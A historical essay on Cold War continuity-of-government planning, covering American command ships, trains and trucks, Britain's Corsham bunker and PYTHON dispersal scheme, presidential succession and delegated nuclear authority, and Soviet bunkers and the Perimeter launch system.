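A ship, train or truck that waited at a known base for tactical warning would have gained little by leaving. To survive, it had to be away from the base and hidden before the attack, and to stay undetected.

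### The Navy's proposal

In November 1960 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, proposed using the cruiser *Northampton* as an emergency command post. He argued that a naval flagship would be the least vulnerable place for the president and his main advisers, and that the staff aboard could serve as an alternate command post if a surprise attack caught those leaders on land. The ship would cruise in Chesapeake Bay and along random routes in coastal waters. The president would reach it by car, helicopter, speedboat or submarine.

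The Air Force, which was preparing its own proposal for an aircraft, was highly critical of the ship. It said that Soviet submarines, trawlers and armed reconnaissance aircraft could watch and attack it, and that an attack on Raven Rock might also cover the waters where the ship cruised.

The point about Raven Rock was weak with regard to blast, because the bay is about 50 miles from the mountain at its nearest, roughly ten times the lethal radius of an 8-megaton warhead against a soft vehicle. But fallout could drift that far, and other obvious targets, including Washington and the naval base at Norfolk, Virginia, were much closer to the water.

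The point about trawlers was stronger. A trawler is cheap and can legally stay near a ship in international waters for days. If it kept reporting the ship's position, a Soviet submarine whose missiles could arrive in ten minutes would need about five warheads to attack the ship, by the table's figures.

The Joint Chiefs concluded in March 1961 that command posts at sea and in the air were both feasible, and the Pentagon went ahead with both. *Northampton* began serving as a command post at sea in March 1962, and *Wright*, a converted light aircraft carrier, joined it a year later. Both sailed from Norfolk and relieved each other every two weeks, so that one was always at sea. With only one ship, there would have been no command post at sea during maintenance.

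### Room, radios and range

Each ship could take a presidential party and about 300 supporting staff and operate for at least two weeks without resupply. *Wright* had a crew of about 1,000, including 200 communications specialists, and carried a team of 39 from the Joint Chiefs. It had air filters and could wash fallout off its decks with seawater.

*Northampton* was less suitable. Its largest command space was 2,400 square feet, and it had no data-processing computers or very-low-frequency radio for reaching submarines. Its antennas were so badly placed that its circuits interfered with one another. The Pentagon had planned to convert a second carrier, *Saipan*, with 12,000 square feet of command space, but dropped it from the programme.

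The War Zone reports that *Northampton* had 60 transmitters and receivers and could process 3,000 messages a day, and that *Wright*'s tallest masts rose 156 feet above its old flight deck. *Wright*'s messages normally went through three purpose-built stations on shore, so the ship depended on fixed sites that an attacker could destroy. If the ship lost those stations, its crew could launch an unmanned helicopter that lifted a very-low-frequency antenna more than two miles into the air.

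This equipment made the ships useful but also easier to find. Few ships looked like *Wright*, and anyone with direction-finding equipment could have tried to locate a vessel that transmitted so much. A ship could avoid transmitting and only listen until it had an order to send, but there is no sign that either ship normally did this.

The choice of cruising area involved a similar trade-off. The ships sometimes ranged between Nova Scotia and the Caribbean. A strip of ocean there 1,500 nautical miles long and 200 wide has an area of 300,000 square nautical miles, and an attacker who didn't know where in the strip the ship was would need about 18,000 one-megaton warheads to cover it. But a president could not have reached a ship in most of that area in time.

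The ships usually stayed within reach of Washington instead. Chesapeake Bay gave some protection from submarines and shortened the helicopter trip, though the trip still took longer than the expected warning time. The bay and its tidal rivers cover about 3,400 square nautical miles, an area that about 200 one-megaton warheads could cover. Fewer would have been needed in practice, because a cruiser could use only the deeper parts, and people on shore could see it pass.

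Escorts could protect a command ship against submarines and aircraft but not against ballistic missiles, and a group of warships is easier to spot than a single ship. Planners wanted the fleet to provide protection "when appropriate". Some crew members believed that an American submarine followed their ship, but The War Zone reports this only as a rumour.

### Why the Navy withdrew them

*Northampton* went on alert during the Cuban missile crisis, and *Wright* did so in 1968 after North Korea captured the American intelligence ship *Pueblo*. Kennedy and Johnson both spent nights aboard the ships, during exercises or foreign trips. One of the ships often followed the president overseas, as *Wright* did when Johnson went to Uruguay in 1967.

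Accounts differ on how much confidence the Pentagon had in the command ships. The War Zone, drawing on a book by the journalist Garrett Graff, reports that they were the first choice for evacuating a president until partway through Nixon's first term. But Wainstein and colleagues write that most people preferred the airborne post, and that even naval officers generally felt the ships were too slow, and too close to Washington, to escape a watchful opponent. Their history draws on the classified record, so it is probably the better guide to what officers thought.

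Wainstein and colleagues write that one ship left service in 1969 and the other shortly after, while The War Zone dates both decommissionings to 1970. The War Zone also cites Soviet spy satellites as a reason for the withdrawal. The satellites may have contributed, but a trawler outside Norfolk was a more immediate problem. Soviet photographic satellites of the 1960s had to return their film to earth, so the pictures were usually days old, and a ship at 30 knots can travel 720 nautical miles in a day.

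The ships' main advantage was endurance, which mattered most if leaders boarded early in a crisis and stayed aboard. Presidents were as reluctant to do that as they were to move to Raven Rock.

### The Army's train

In early 1961, the Joint Chiefs' study group also looked at a train that the Army had fitted out as a mobile command post. WSEG had recently named trains and ships as suitable vehicles. Little else is known about the Army's train. The Joint Chiefs endorsed the ship and the aircraft that March but not the train, and the official history gives no reason.

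The closest measurements from that time come from the Air Force's trials of trains for the Minuteman missile. The trials tested the movement of a weapon, not a command post, and none of the trains carried a complete missile. But the crews had to move unpredictably on commercial railways, stay hidden and receive orders, as the crew of a command train would.

In 1958 the Air Force studied putting missiles on trains. *Highball! Missiles and Trains* (Pomeroy, 2010) describes a plan for 300 missiles on 100 trains, with each train operating along 600 miles of track. Planners estimated that if the Soviets knew which line a train was on, 30 warheads along it, one every 20 miles, would be certain to destroy the train.

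Trains were harder to target if they moved for more hours each day. The study group assumed that the Soviets needed seven days to find a train, report it and aim a missile at it. On that assumption, the Soviets could target about 70 percent of a force that moved five hours a day, but less than 30 percent of one that moved seventeen. The group still concluded that silos were better, because the Soviets would eventually have enough warheads to cover the tracks.

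That conclusion applies less strongly to a command post. The missile trains had to stay near points surveyed in advance, because their crews needed an exact position to aim from. A command train could in principle have used much more of the country's rail network, which had over 200,000 miles of line. At 20 miles per warhead, an attacker would need about 10,000 warheads to cover the whole network, and would destroy only one or two trains instead of 100.

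### What the 1960 trials showed

Four test trains ran from Hill Air Force Base, Utah, between June and August 1960. They averaged 24 miles an hour rather than the 30 planners had assumed. Boeing, the Minuteman missile's main contractor, judged that random movement over large parts of the rail network was feasible, and the Air Force agreed.

*Working on the Railroad . . . SAC Style* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1960) is an account by an Air Force sergeant who rode on one of the trains. Its eleven cars carried 42 people about 2,300 miles in ten days. The commander gave the railway 30 minutes to two hours' notice of each move and did not tell it in advance where he would stop. He got the exact siding he asked for all but once.

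This kept the schedule secret, but railway dispatchers still had to know where the train was to keep other trains out of its way, and residents of one Wyoming hamlet watched it pull out. A Soviet agent could have learned its location from someone who worked on the line, without following the train.

Radio was a harder problem. The officer in charge of the communications car said the crew kept transmissions to a minimum because a long-range direction finder could otherwise follow the train, but that keeping in touch had been "no great problem". However, Pomeroy writes that several high-frequency messages from Hill never reached the trains in the tests, and that the commanders had to send so many movement reports that the network was overwhelmed. The reports also gave the Soviets more chances to locate the trains.

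SAC's remedy was to let each commander move as he liked within an assigned area, much as a submarine captain does, and report less. This would suit a missile train, which mainly has to receive messages, but would be harder for a command post, which has to collect reports, send orders and remain reachable by its superiors and subordinates.

The trials also measured how long the crews took to respond to a launch order, which was between 27 and 36 minutes on the third train. The fourth train's crew once responded in four minutes, but took 36 when the order came during a crew change. Part of the delay came from contacting a dispatcher about a siding. A command train that only had to pass on a go code could have been faster, provided the code got through.

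McNamara cancelled the missile trains in December 1961.

### Alaska's command train

Twenty years later the Air Force did put a command post on rails. *An Ace in the Hole* (Allen 1993), a history of the train by an Air Force unit historian, gives better evidence than the Minuteman trials of what it was like to run one.

In 1981 Lieutenant General Lynwood Clark, who led the Alaskan Air Command, wanted an alternate headquarters from which to reorganise his forces if a nuclear attack destroyed Elmendorf Air Force Base, near Anchorage. The Alaska Railroad gave him five surplus cars from the 1940s. Airmen and railway workers converted them in 1982 for about $303,000, including the radios. One car held the command centre, another had 14 bunks and a kitchen, and the others carried water, generators and fuel. The usual staff was 20 at first and more than 40 by 1988.

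The train stayed at Elmendorf until an exercise or an emergency, then went to one of several places chosen in advance for their access to commercial telephone lines. The Air Force had no locomotive for it and had to hire one from the railway, at $1,700 or more for even a local move. The staff needed to leave during the crisis before an attack, because half an hour's warning of missiles would hardly have been enough to get the train away from the base it was supposed to replace.

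Once it had left, the train might have been fairly safe. The railway's main line from Seward to Fairbanks is about 470 miles long. If a one-megaton warhead overturns a train 3.8 nautical miles away, it covers nearly 9 miles of track, so covering the whole line would take more than 50 warheads. An attacker might have used that many against the president's command post, but probably not against a regional one. The Soviets would have needed fewer if they had known the train's preselected stops.

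For most of the 1980s, the train's biggest weakness was unreliable radio communication. Its original radios were modified amateur sets, and its antennas could not handle the full power of the transmitters. Allen writes that the crew was sometimes "lucky to be able to talk across Elmendorf". People blamed the northern atmosphere for years before the unit's officers concluded that the main problem was the antennas. The communications organisation responsible for the equipment showed little interest in it, and its personnel sometimes took parts from the train to repair other systems.

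New radios solved most of this in April 1989. With a long wire antenna, the train could also reach a backup team in Colorado that belonged to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command. The train had to stop to use the antenna because the crew strung the wire from a mast on the train to a tree or some other support. Contact was still difficult around sunrise.

Cold was another problem. During an exercise in early 1989, at 30 degrees below zero, heaters burned out and the sewer lines froze, while the communications car still needed air conditioning because its old equipment gave off so much heat. In January 1991, two security policemen driving past noticed a small fire under the parked train, probably caused by short-circuited heating tape. The fire chief thought the fire could have destroyed the whole post.

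New generators in 1989 could run for more than 30 days on the fuel aboard, far longer than any command aircraft could stay in the air. In October 1992 the train left Elmendorf in a snowstorm that had closed the base, and its staff commanded air defence for the Alaskan region for two days. On that trip the crew found that their uniforms stood out "like a beacon" in a civilian area, so someone suggested wearing brown coveralls.

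By then the cars were nearly 50 years old, and senior officers doubted that the threat justified keeping them. They suggested relying on an E-3 radar aircraft or a C-130 transport instead. The unit replied that the train cost only about $25,000 a year to maintain. Lieutenant General Thomas McInerney, who commanded the Eleventh Air Force in Alaska, added that only one of the E-3s based at Elmendorf was available, too few to sustain the job for long. General Jimmie Adams, who commanded the Pacific Air Forces, eventually let the unit keep the train but gave it no extra money. In August 1992 the unit received six cars from a cancelled programme to put the Peacekeeper missile on trains. Unlike the old cars, these were protected against electromagnetic pulse.

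A White House military team visited in October 1991 to study whether a train could provide emergency communications for a president. Allen does not record any result.

### Trucks

A truck is easier to hide than a train because there are far more roads than railways, no dispatcher has to know where the truck is, and a plain van looks like thousands of others. But a truck has little room, and a convoy with fuel, spare parts and armed guards is much more noticeable than one van.

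The Pentagon considered a National Mobile Land Command Post in the 1960s and shelved it. The idea returned when planners began preparing for a nuclear war that might last weeks or months. *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications*, an October 1981 study for the Congressional Budget Office by Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard, reported that a Pentagon office was developing a prototype truck-mounted command post.

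They described a fleet of small command centres in trucks similar to commercial moving vans. Some would always be on the road, moving randomly and covertly away from likely targets, and the rest would join them in a crisis. Crews would draw on fuel, food and spare parts stored in places the Soviets were unlikely to attack. The command aircraft would handle most command tasks at first, and the trucks would gradually take over as the aircraft had to land.

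Dividing the work between aircraft and trucks was sensible because aircraft are hard to hit in the first hour but need runways and maintenance, while trucks can park and keep operating. Hamre and colleagues accepted that small, covert units could do only a limited range of tasks and would add little during the attack.

The fleet's size would have mattered as much as its movement. Suppose ten trucks are out, any one of them can do the job, and the attacker has an 80 percent chance of finding and destroying each. The chance that at least one survives is

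1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89 percent.

That assumes the trucks succeed or fail independently. If they all used the same recognisable radio signal, an attacker who learned to track one could track the rest, and the figure could fall towards 20 percent.

The truck posts would have cost about $580 million over ten years, in 1982 dollars, judging by the difference between two of the study's budget options. Two more Boeing 747 command posts would have cost about $600 million. The trucks would have needed a large staff, however. Hamre and colleagues estimated that running them, together with mobile radio transmitters and replacement satellites, would cost up to $130 million a year.

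They also suggested a command truck that could drive into a transport aircraft. On warning, the aircraft would take off, the staff would command from on board, and after landing they would drive away. The Army was developing such a system for C-130 and C-141 transports. The aircraft would no longer have needed to find one usable runway after another, but it would still have had to make its first takeoff before the missiles arrived.

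Much less is documented about what the Air Force actually deployed. Pike's *C3I*, a directory of American command systems last updated in 2000, lists a "CINC Mobile Alternate Headquarters", a mobile post for the commander of the strategic forces, but gives no details. Wikipedia's *55th Mobile Command and Control Squadron* links that headquarters to an Air Force unit that received awards for periods between 1994 and 2006. This suggests a working convoy but does not show how often the trucks moved or whether any were always away from base. The NORAD backup team that Alaska's train tried to reach reportedly used trucks as well.

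Some vehicles that enthusiasts describe as mobile command posts were communications vehicles that connected a travelling president to command posts elsewhere. *WHCA Mobile Communication Vehicles*, a page of recollections about the White House Communications Agency, describes vans and motorhomes from the 1970s and 1980s with switchboards, radios and satellite terminals. They had communications crews but no battle staff.

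## Dispersing leaders in Britain and the United States

Bunkers, aircraft and convoys were mostly attempts to keep particular leaders alive. Dispersal instead protects the office by placing several people who could hold it in separate locations. Planners accept that an attack will kill some of them, perhaps including the current holder. Britain adopted this approach for its central government in the 1960s, after more than a decade of planning to put everyone in one bunker.

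### One bunker for the whole government

In October 1953 a working party under Thomas Padmore, a senior Treasury official, began planning how to govern Britain during a nuclear war. According to Subterranea Britannica's *Struggle for Survival*, a history based on released government files, the working party first proposed keeping about 6,000 people in protected buildings in London. The hydrogen bomb made that plan hopeless, and in September 1955 the prime minister, Anthony Eden, approved one centred on Spring Quarry, a disused underground factory at Corsham in Wiltshire.

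The site had about 800 rooms some 90 feet below ground. It could hold 4,000 people and operate for 30 days while sealed off. Under the 1962 staffing plan, nearly a third of the occupants would handle communications. Officials changed the site's code name every few years, and the best known are Burlington (1961 to 1963) and Turnstile (1963 to 1969).

Existing plans already called for dispersing much of the government. After an attack, a minister in each region would take full powers as regional commissioner, and the staff at Corsham would handle only the work that had to be done centrally, such as foreign relations and control of the armed forces.

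The bunker's blast wall and entrances could withstand only 80 psi, and planners in the early 1960s thought it would survive a 3-megaton explosion at least a mile away. They calculated that a missile with a CEP of half a mile had a 99 percent chance of destroying the bunker, though the standard kill formula gives 94 percent for those figures. Most of the cables also ran through a neighbouring Royal Air Force centre that the same warhead could disable from three and a half miles away. A missile that missed the bunker by three miles could therefore have left its 4,000 occupants alive but largely unable to communicate with the outside.

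### Why secrecy was not enough

Corsham's best protection was that the Soviet Union might not know about it, but that secrecy would be lost once the staff moved in and turned on the radios. In January 1961, 562 people knew both where the site was and what it was for. Most of the staff assigned to it did not know of their assignment and so could not train for it. In 1962, a Defence Ministry planner complained that he was making decisions about the site although nobody would tell him where it was. Telephones and teleprinters stayed in storage to support the cover story that the site was a government depot, and the armed forces expected to need up to four weeks to get their communications working there.

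By the early 1960s the Security Service, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, suspected that the Soviets already knew about the site. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Art of Officialdom After the Apocalypse (Part 1)* (2021), an article on a British defence blog, goes further, saying planners assumed the Soviets had found the site and aimed warheads at it.

There was also too little time to fill it. The original plan allowed seven days of preparation before an attack, but the Berlin and Cuban crises led officials to reduce that to two or three. In July 1961 the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had directed that the central government stay in London throughout a crisis. The cabinet secretary explained that the main task then would be to avoid a war, which required the most senior people to be at their usual desks. Macmillan and a party of about 25 might leave by helicopter at the last moment,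 if there was still time before Soviet missiles arrived.

Planners tried to arrange a reserve for Corsham, but by 1964 it had none. They reduced a proposed second headquarters at Drakelow, near Kidderminster, from 1,500 people to 100, then suspended work on it because of the cost. Another scheme, TACK, would have put four groups of fewer than 30 people, each led by a "Deputy Reserve Prime Minister", in regional headquarters. There was no money or space for them, and the Soviets knew about those headquarters too.

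### PYTHON

TACK already provided for several small groups, any of which could act as the government. This was also the main feature of the plan that replaced Corsham, which planners had adopted under the name PYTHON by 1965. They chose sites in 1966, and the plan came into force on 1 May 1968.

Subterranea Britannica describes up to eight groups of about 80 people. Each would be led by a senior minister designated to act as prime minister, with a second minister for defence and overseas affairs and a third for home affairs. Some reports give 150 people per group, perhaps because they include signallers and other support staff. Thin Pinstriped Line's *Planning For the End* (2021) gives 100 to 250 people and probably four to six ministers ranked as prime ministers in waiting. The number of groups may have varied over the years.

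The sites included naval air bases in Cornwall and Dorset, a castle in the Scottish Highlands, a university building in Aberystwyth and a ship in a Scottish sea loch. Officials looked for existing accommodation, independent power and water, protection from fallout, and distance from likely targets. The naval bases seem a strange choice given the last criterion, since the Soviets might have attacked them anyway.

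A rough calculation shows what PYTHON gained. Assume that Soviet missiles are 70 percent reliable and that any missile that works destroys a PYTHON site. Using the planners' own figure of 99 percent for Corsham, two missiles would have given the Soviets about a 90 percent chance of destroying it. If they sent two at each of eight PYTHON sites, the chance of destroying all eight would be

(1 − 0.3²)^8 ≈ 47 percent.

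The Soviets would have needed four missiles per site, or 32 in all, to raise their chance of destroying every site above 90 percent. This assumes that they knew every location, since missiles aimed at the known sites would not have destroyed one they had missed. By the 1970s, 32 missiles were not many for the Soviet Union, so PYTHON still depended on secrecy, although the discovery of one site would no longer have been fatal.

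The groups would keep radio silence until the attack was over. After about 30 days the survivors would gather at Corsham, if it still existed, or at another meeting place, and form a government for the recovery. They would control the armed forces, conduct foreign relations, direct shipping and air transport, and coordinate the regional commissioners. The senior surviving group would also control any remaining nuclear weapons.

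Planners in 1978 assumed that at least two groups would reach Corsham within a month and that about 1,000 people, including other staff, would eventually work there. The bunker was therefore still useful as a meeting place, though nobody could rely on it to survive the attack.

Thin Pinstriped Line says that the groups would have found one another over the home defence radio network of the Territorial Army, Britain's part-time reserve. This was probably CONRAD, which territorial signal units ran for the regional teams and military headquarters. After an attack, each surviving station would call on an agreed frequency to reach one of three "gateway" stations, which would connect it to the rest, so the network needed at least one gateway to survive.

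Nobody ever rehearsed PYTHON, because an exercise might have revealed that Corsham was no longer the real wartime seat of government. Thin Pinstriped Line doubts that officials and officers brought together without training would have made a convincing government, and expects a stopgap at best. That seems fair, but Corsham's staff had not trained for their roles either, and there were 4,000 of them to organise.

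### The American successors

American planners considered dispersing leaders at about the same time. The interagency committee that in 1962 found it almost impossible to move a president out of Washington in a crisis proposed moving possible successors instead. The Office of Emergency Planning, which led the study, was responsible for keeping the government running after an attack. In order of preference, the committee's options were:

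1. keep at least one successor in a dispersed, hardened or mobile site at all times;
2. scatter several successors at random, away from likely targets, at all times;
3. scatter several successors only when international tension was high.

The order was meant to provide reasonable protection without disrupting normal business too much. Keeping one successor away would take only one official out of Washington, but the protection would depend entirely on that official's hiding place or bunker. Scattering several would give much better odds that one survived, but the government would have to run with part of the cabinet permanently missing. Waiting for a crisis would avoid most of this disruption but would not protect against a surprise attack.

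There is no sign that President Kennedy approved or rejected these options, but the Joint Chiefs included them in their planning assumptions. Military plans therefore relied on arrangements that may never have been made.

Six years later, WSEG Report 129 examined the command of nuclear forces between 1970 and 1975. It estimated that the Soviets had a high chance of killing the president, the vice president and 14 other successors within five or six minutes of the first launch. It concluded that obtaining a decision from one of these people would remain "the most uncertain of events" needed for retaliation.

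Sixteen potential presidents sounds like a lot of protection. If each had a 90 percent chance of dying, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would survive would be

1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 81 percent.

But the successors normally worked in Washington, where the same few warheads could kill them all. If they lived or died together, the chance that any survived would be only 10 percent. Adding more successors would hardly have helped, but sending an existing one to Nebraska would have.

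### Delegating the decision

In 1968, WSEG recommended delegating in advance the authority to retaliate. It thought nothing else could give high assurance that the forces would receive an order.

The Joint Chiefs had suggested a way to do this in 1960. In a declared emergency, authority would pass from the president or vice president to the secretary of defense or his deputy, and then to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs or the senior service chief. An official could act if nobody at a higher level was available. This would have kept the decision with people who, unlike most of the presidential successors, dealt with military matters every day, and saved the time needed to find and install a new president.

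In 1961 Partridge's task force proposed an Emergency Representative of the President, who would assume war powers until the president or a successor became available. The Pentagon and the White House both objected. The proposal gave this person authority to run a whole war, when the immediate need was only for someone to order retaliation, and it raised awkward questions about civilian control.

Delegation had the same weaknesses as orders given in advance. The secretary of defense and the service chiefs worked across the river from the White House, so they were about as likely to die in an attack as the president, and commanders elsewhere might misread the attack.

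A public announcement would have helped deter the Soviets by showing them that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. The Joint Chiefs at one point wanted to tell them for that reason. But leaving the Soviets unsure might have deterred them almost as well, without telling Americans that generals could start using nuclear weapons on their own. Wainstein and colleagues, commenting on WSEG's recommendation, write only that presidents had compelling "political and psychological reasons" for not delegating publicly.

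Files declassified since the 1990s show that in the late 1950s Eisenhower secretly authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to reach him.

Britain also secretly delegated the authority to retaliate. From 1961 the prime minister appointed two "nuclear deputies" who could order retaliation in his absence after discussing it with the American president. One would stay in London and the other go to Corsham. Macmillan chose Rab Butler and Selwyn Lloyd, and wrote "First gravedigger" and "Second gravedigger" against their names. Subterranea Britannica adds that a "competent military authority" could order retaliation if it was certain that a nuclear attack had taken place and could not consult the prime minister.

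### Submarines, motels and schools

The Carter administration returned to the question of successors, and its National Security Council compared ways to protect them. Officials filed the comparison with the papers of a civil defence meeting on 12 June 1980, and it appears in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume IV, National Security Policy*. An accompanying paper on the Soviet threat noted that the locations of the main federal relocation sites were public knowledge, and concluded that the Soviets would use as many warheads as needed to destroy them.

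The successors therefore needed somewhere else to go. The working group wanted a system that could run on its own for 30 days during a war, and rated the options in the table below. Censors removed the name of one option, but its place in the table and the surrounding text suggest it was an aircraft.

| Option | Survivability | Endurance | Ability to do the job | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
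| Submarine | High | Good | Poor | High |
| Surface ship | Low to moderate | Good | Poor to moderate | High |
| Aircraft (inferred) | High | Poor | Moderate | Moderate to high |
| Prepared sites, staying at one | Low to moderate | Good | Good | Moderate to very high |
| Prepared sites, moving between them | Moderate to high | Good | Moderate to good | Low to high |
| Unprepared sites, staying at one | Low | Good | Good | Very low |
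| Unprepared sites, moving between them | High | Moderate to good | Moderate to good | Low to moderate |
| Road convoy, fully mobile | High | Poor | Poor | High |

The Navy had found in a study that it could convert a Polaris missile submarine into a national command post. But the president or successor would have had great difficulty meeting the submarine in time, and connecting it to the warning networks would have given away its position. Submarines were also built mainly to receive messages, while a president would have had to send many. Aircraft had staff and communications suited to commanding forces, but these would probably not have let a president carry out the office's civilian duties as well.

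On land, the prepared sites would have fallout protection, supplies and telephone connections. The working group considered between 20 and 650 of them. If the Soviets had a list of 650 sites but did not know which one a successor was using, hitting 65 would give them a one-in-ten chance of hitting the right one. They might need to hit only one if they picked up the successor's radio signals.

Unprepared sites could be motels, schools, armouries or small government buildings. Each successor would have two to four support teams with communications equipment, and they would move at random between sites. The National Security Council staff thought this was the most cost-effective option, though they warned that they had not done a definitive analysis.

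The ratings are only judgements, but the preference makes sense. An ordinary motel costs almost nothing to prepare, and there are far too many for an attacker to hit them all. Because the team keeps moving, the enemy doesn't have a whole month to find it in one place. Unlike a convoy that is always on the road, the team can also stop, plug into the telephone network and work. The equipment is the weak point, because a group of communications vehicles outside a school is much easier to notice than the person it serves.

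The successors would also have needed time to leave Washington. American intelligence agencies expected an extreme crisis before any war in Europe, and most thought the Warsaw Pact would spend at least eight days preparing. If they were right, the successors could have dispersed before the attack, as the 1962 committee's last option required.

### Presidential Directive 58

Carter signed Presidential Directive 58 the same month. Burr reported in 2012 that it was still classified, but the Joint Chiefs' internal history describes some of its contents. The presidency was to survive "the most stressing conditions" and still be able to choose among retaliatory strikes. The wording refers to the presidency as an office, not to a particular president, so dispersal fits it well. It is not publicly known whether Carter chose the motels.

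The record for the 1980s is even thinner. Press accounts describe Reagan-era plans for teams to leave Washington separately, each with a cabinet member ready to act as president. The declassified documents do not show how well these teams could communicate or how likely they were to survive. Burr wrote that the effectiveness of Reagan's spending on command and control was a story yet to be told.

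### Finding out who is in charge

Dispersing leaders makes it more likely that at least one survives, but the survivors then have to work out which of them is in charge. Ranking them in advance helps only if they can find out which of the others have died.

Take the minister third in line in a plan like PYTHON. Suppose that each of the two above him has a 50 percent chance of surviving and that, if alive, each has a 50 percent chance of getting through by radio. The chance of hearing nothing from one of them is 75 percent: 50 percent because he is dead, and 25 percent because he is alive but cannot get through. If one is silent, the chance that he is dead is

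0.5/0.75 ≈ 67 percent.

If both are silent, the chance that both are dead is about 44 percent. A minister who took over at that point would more likely than not have a living superior, who might be giving different orders.

Better radios would help much more here than adding more groups. If each surviving minister could get through 90 percent of the time, silence from both would mean an 83 percent chance that both were dead.

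A surviving leader must also convince everyone else that they are in charge. In Britain, the Queen could have settled this by appointing a prime minister. Oneindia's *Classified papers reveal a 'Floating bunker' to help Queen escape nuke attack* (2010) reports historian Peter Hennessy's view that planners had to keep her apart from senior ministers for this reason. Under the plan he found, she would have gone to sea on the royal yacht *Britannia* with the Duke of Edinburgh and the home secretary. An earlier plan, from 1963, provided an army force of about 1,300 to guard the royal family on land. Under either plan, she could have appointed a prime minister only if the dispersed groups could contact her.

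American law sets the order of succession, so nobody has to appoint a successor. But a general who received an attack order from a cabinet secretary he had never met would need a way to check that the order was genuine and that everyone higher on the list was dead. Giving each successor codes and a trusted military staff would make this easier, though each extra set of codes is one more that an enemy could steal or an official could misuse.

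In 1960, WSEG found that the vice president was the only successor who received full briefings. A successor lower in the line might have had to choose among nuclear war plans within minutes of first seeing them. Regular briefings and exercises would have reduced this risk, but they would also have taken officials away from their departments and revealed the plans to more people.

Communication was harder to fix, because a group that transmitted to find the others would also help the enemy find it. Under PYTHON, the groups would wait before making contact. They could stay silent for a month because they did not have to order the first retaliation. Thin Pinstriped Line finds no declassified plan for the most senior ministers to escape, and concludes that the War Cabinet would have stayed in London, authorised the use of nuclear weapons and died there.

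The American planners wanted more from a successor. If the president died before giving an order, someone had to take over soon enough to use forces that were themselves under attack, and then perhaps direct them for weeks. A successor who was hiding and out of contact could do neither. One already aboard a command aircraft, with codes and a staff, could at least give the first order, if someone could tell him the president was dead.

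## Soviet bunkers, mobile posts and the Perimeter launch system

Soviet leaders faced the same danger as their American counterparts, but they built shelters on a much larger scale and put less effort into command aircraft. In the 1980s they also built Perimeter, a system that could order retaliation after they had been killed. Nearly everything known about the shelters comes from American intelligence estimates of the time, while information about Perimeter comes almost entirely from Soviet officers and designers who talked after the Cold War.

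### The shelters

The most detailed estimate is the CIA's *Soviet Wartime Management* (1983), an interagency memorandum that drew heavily on people who had served in the system. Its analysts counted about 179,000 officials who would run the country during a nuclear war, from the national leadership down to city districts. Most of them would leave for sites outside the cities before an attack. The top leaders had deep underground complexes at Sharapovo and Chekhov, near Moscow, which the Soviets had been enlarging for more than a decade. The analysts had recently concluded that these complexes were deeper, harder and much less vulnerable than previously thought.

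Most of the other sites could not survive an attack if the Americans found them, though destroying an underground one would generally require several accurate, high-yield weapons. The Soviets therefore relied on hiding the sites as well as hardening them.

The totals are uncertain. Lippold, following the Pentagon's published assessments, gives at least 80 command sites around Moscow and more than 1,500 other bunkers across the country. The CIA's analysts inferred from the structure of the Soviet government that it needed 821 to 1,642 sites outside the cities, depending on whether each body had one or two, and believed that the Soviets had built at least the lower number. They estimated that the whole programme would have cost $28 billion to $56 billion to build in the United States, but the sites they had identified accounted for only about $5 billion, so about four-fifths of even the lower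 figure was extrapolated.

An earlier CIA assessment, quoted in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, found enough hardened space for virtually all the leadership, which the agency then put at about 110,000 people. The later figure of 179,000 is higher mainly because analysts counted more types of officials, so it is not evidence of new construction.

Lippold also cites estimates that destroying the entire Soviet command system would take more than 2,000 warheads, while 50 to 100 could destroy the fixed parts of the American one. This comparison makes the Soviet leaders look safer than they were. Most of the bunkers were for people who ran railways, republics and factories and could not order a nuclear attack. The CIA thought the top leadership needed only 8 to 16 sites. At four warheads per site, for illustration, an attack on all 16 would use 64. The top leaders' safety depended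 much more on whether those warheads could destroy the deepest sites than on the number of bunkers elsewhere.

Blair (1993) reported in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia was still building deep command posts in the Urals with hardened antennas for sending orders to submerged submarines.

### Aircraft, trains and trucks

The Soviets had an airborne command post, but Lippold doubted its quality, based on a congressional hearing from 1979, ten years before he wrote. His judgement may have been out of date, because during the 1980s the Soviets began converting Il-86 airliners into the command aircraft now called the Il-80. He also describes the Bear J, an aircraft that relayed orders to submarines much as the US Navy's TACAMO did.

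There is much less evidence for rail and road posts, and no Soviet command train or truck convoy seems to be as well documented publicly as Alaska's train. The CIA's analysts mentioned mobile communications equipment, and exercises in which local civil defence command posts moved frequently and generally used temporary structures. They predicted that the Soviets would make more use of mobile posts, especially for some top leaders, as American weapons improved. But they doubted that the Soviets could run the country from mobile posts alone after a large attack, and expected fixed sites to remain the core of the system.

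### How Perimeter worked

Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command at the Brookings Institution, pieced together his account from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated Perimeter. American officials confirmed key details. He describes the following sequence:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest military command, sends a message from its underground war room in Moscow to a radio bunker at Chekhov, about 40 miles to the south. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and it gives the bunker the ability to act on its own.
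2. Equipment in the bunker, where a small crew is on duty, checks for nuclear explosions nearby and for a break in communications with the General Staff.
3. If it detects both, the apparatus assembles a launch order complete with unlock codes. It transmits the order through a buried low-frequency antenna to rocket sites as far as 600 miles away.
4. Command rockets, hidden in silos or on mobile launchers, record the order and take off.
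5. During a flight of about 30 minutes, the rockets pass over the missile fields and broadcast the signal to fire.

This arrangement largely avoided the antenna problem that had troubled the planners of the Deep Underground Command Center. The buried antenna had to send only one short order over a few hundred miles, and the rockets then broadcast it from high above the damage. SAC's command rockets did the same job, but a crew had to load the order and launch them.

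The Soviets tested Perimeter's launch chain on 13 November 1984. A simulated war room in Leningrad activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order to one of them, which flew to a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual in them. The test showed that the relay could launch a missile, but it could not show that the equipment would survive a nuclear attack or that the sensors would recognise one correctly.

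### How automatic was it?

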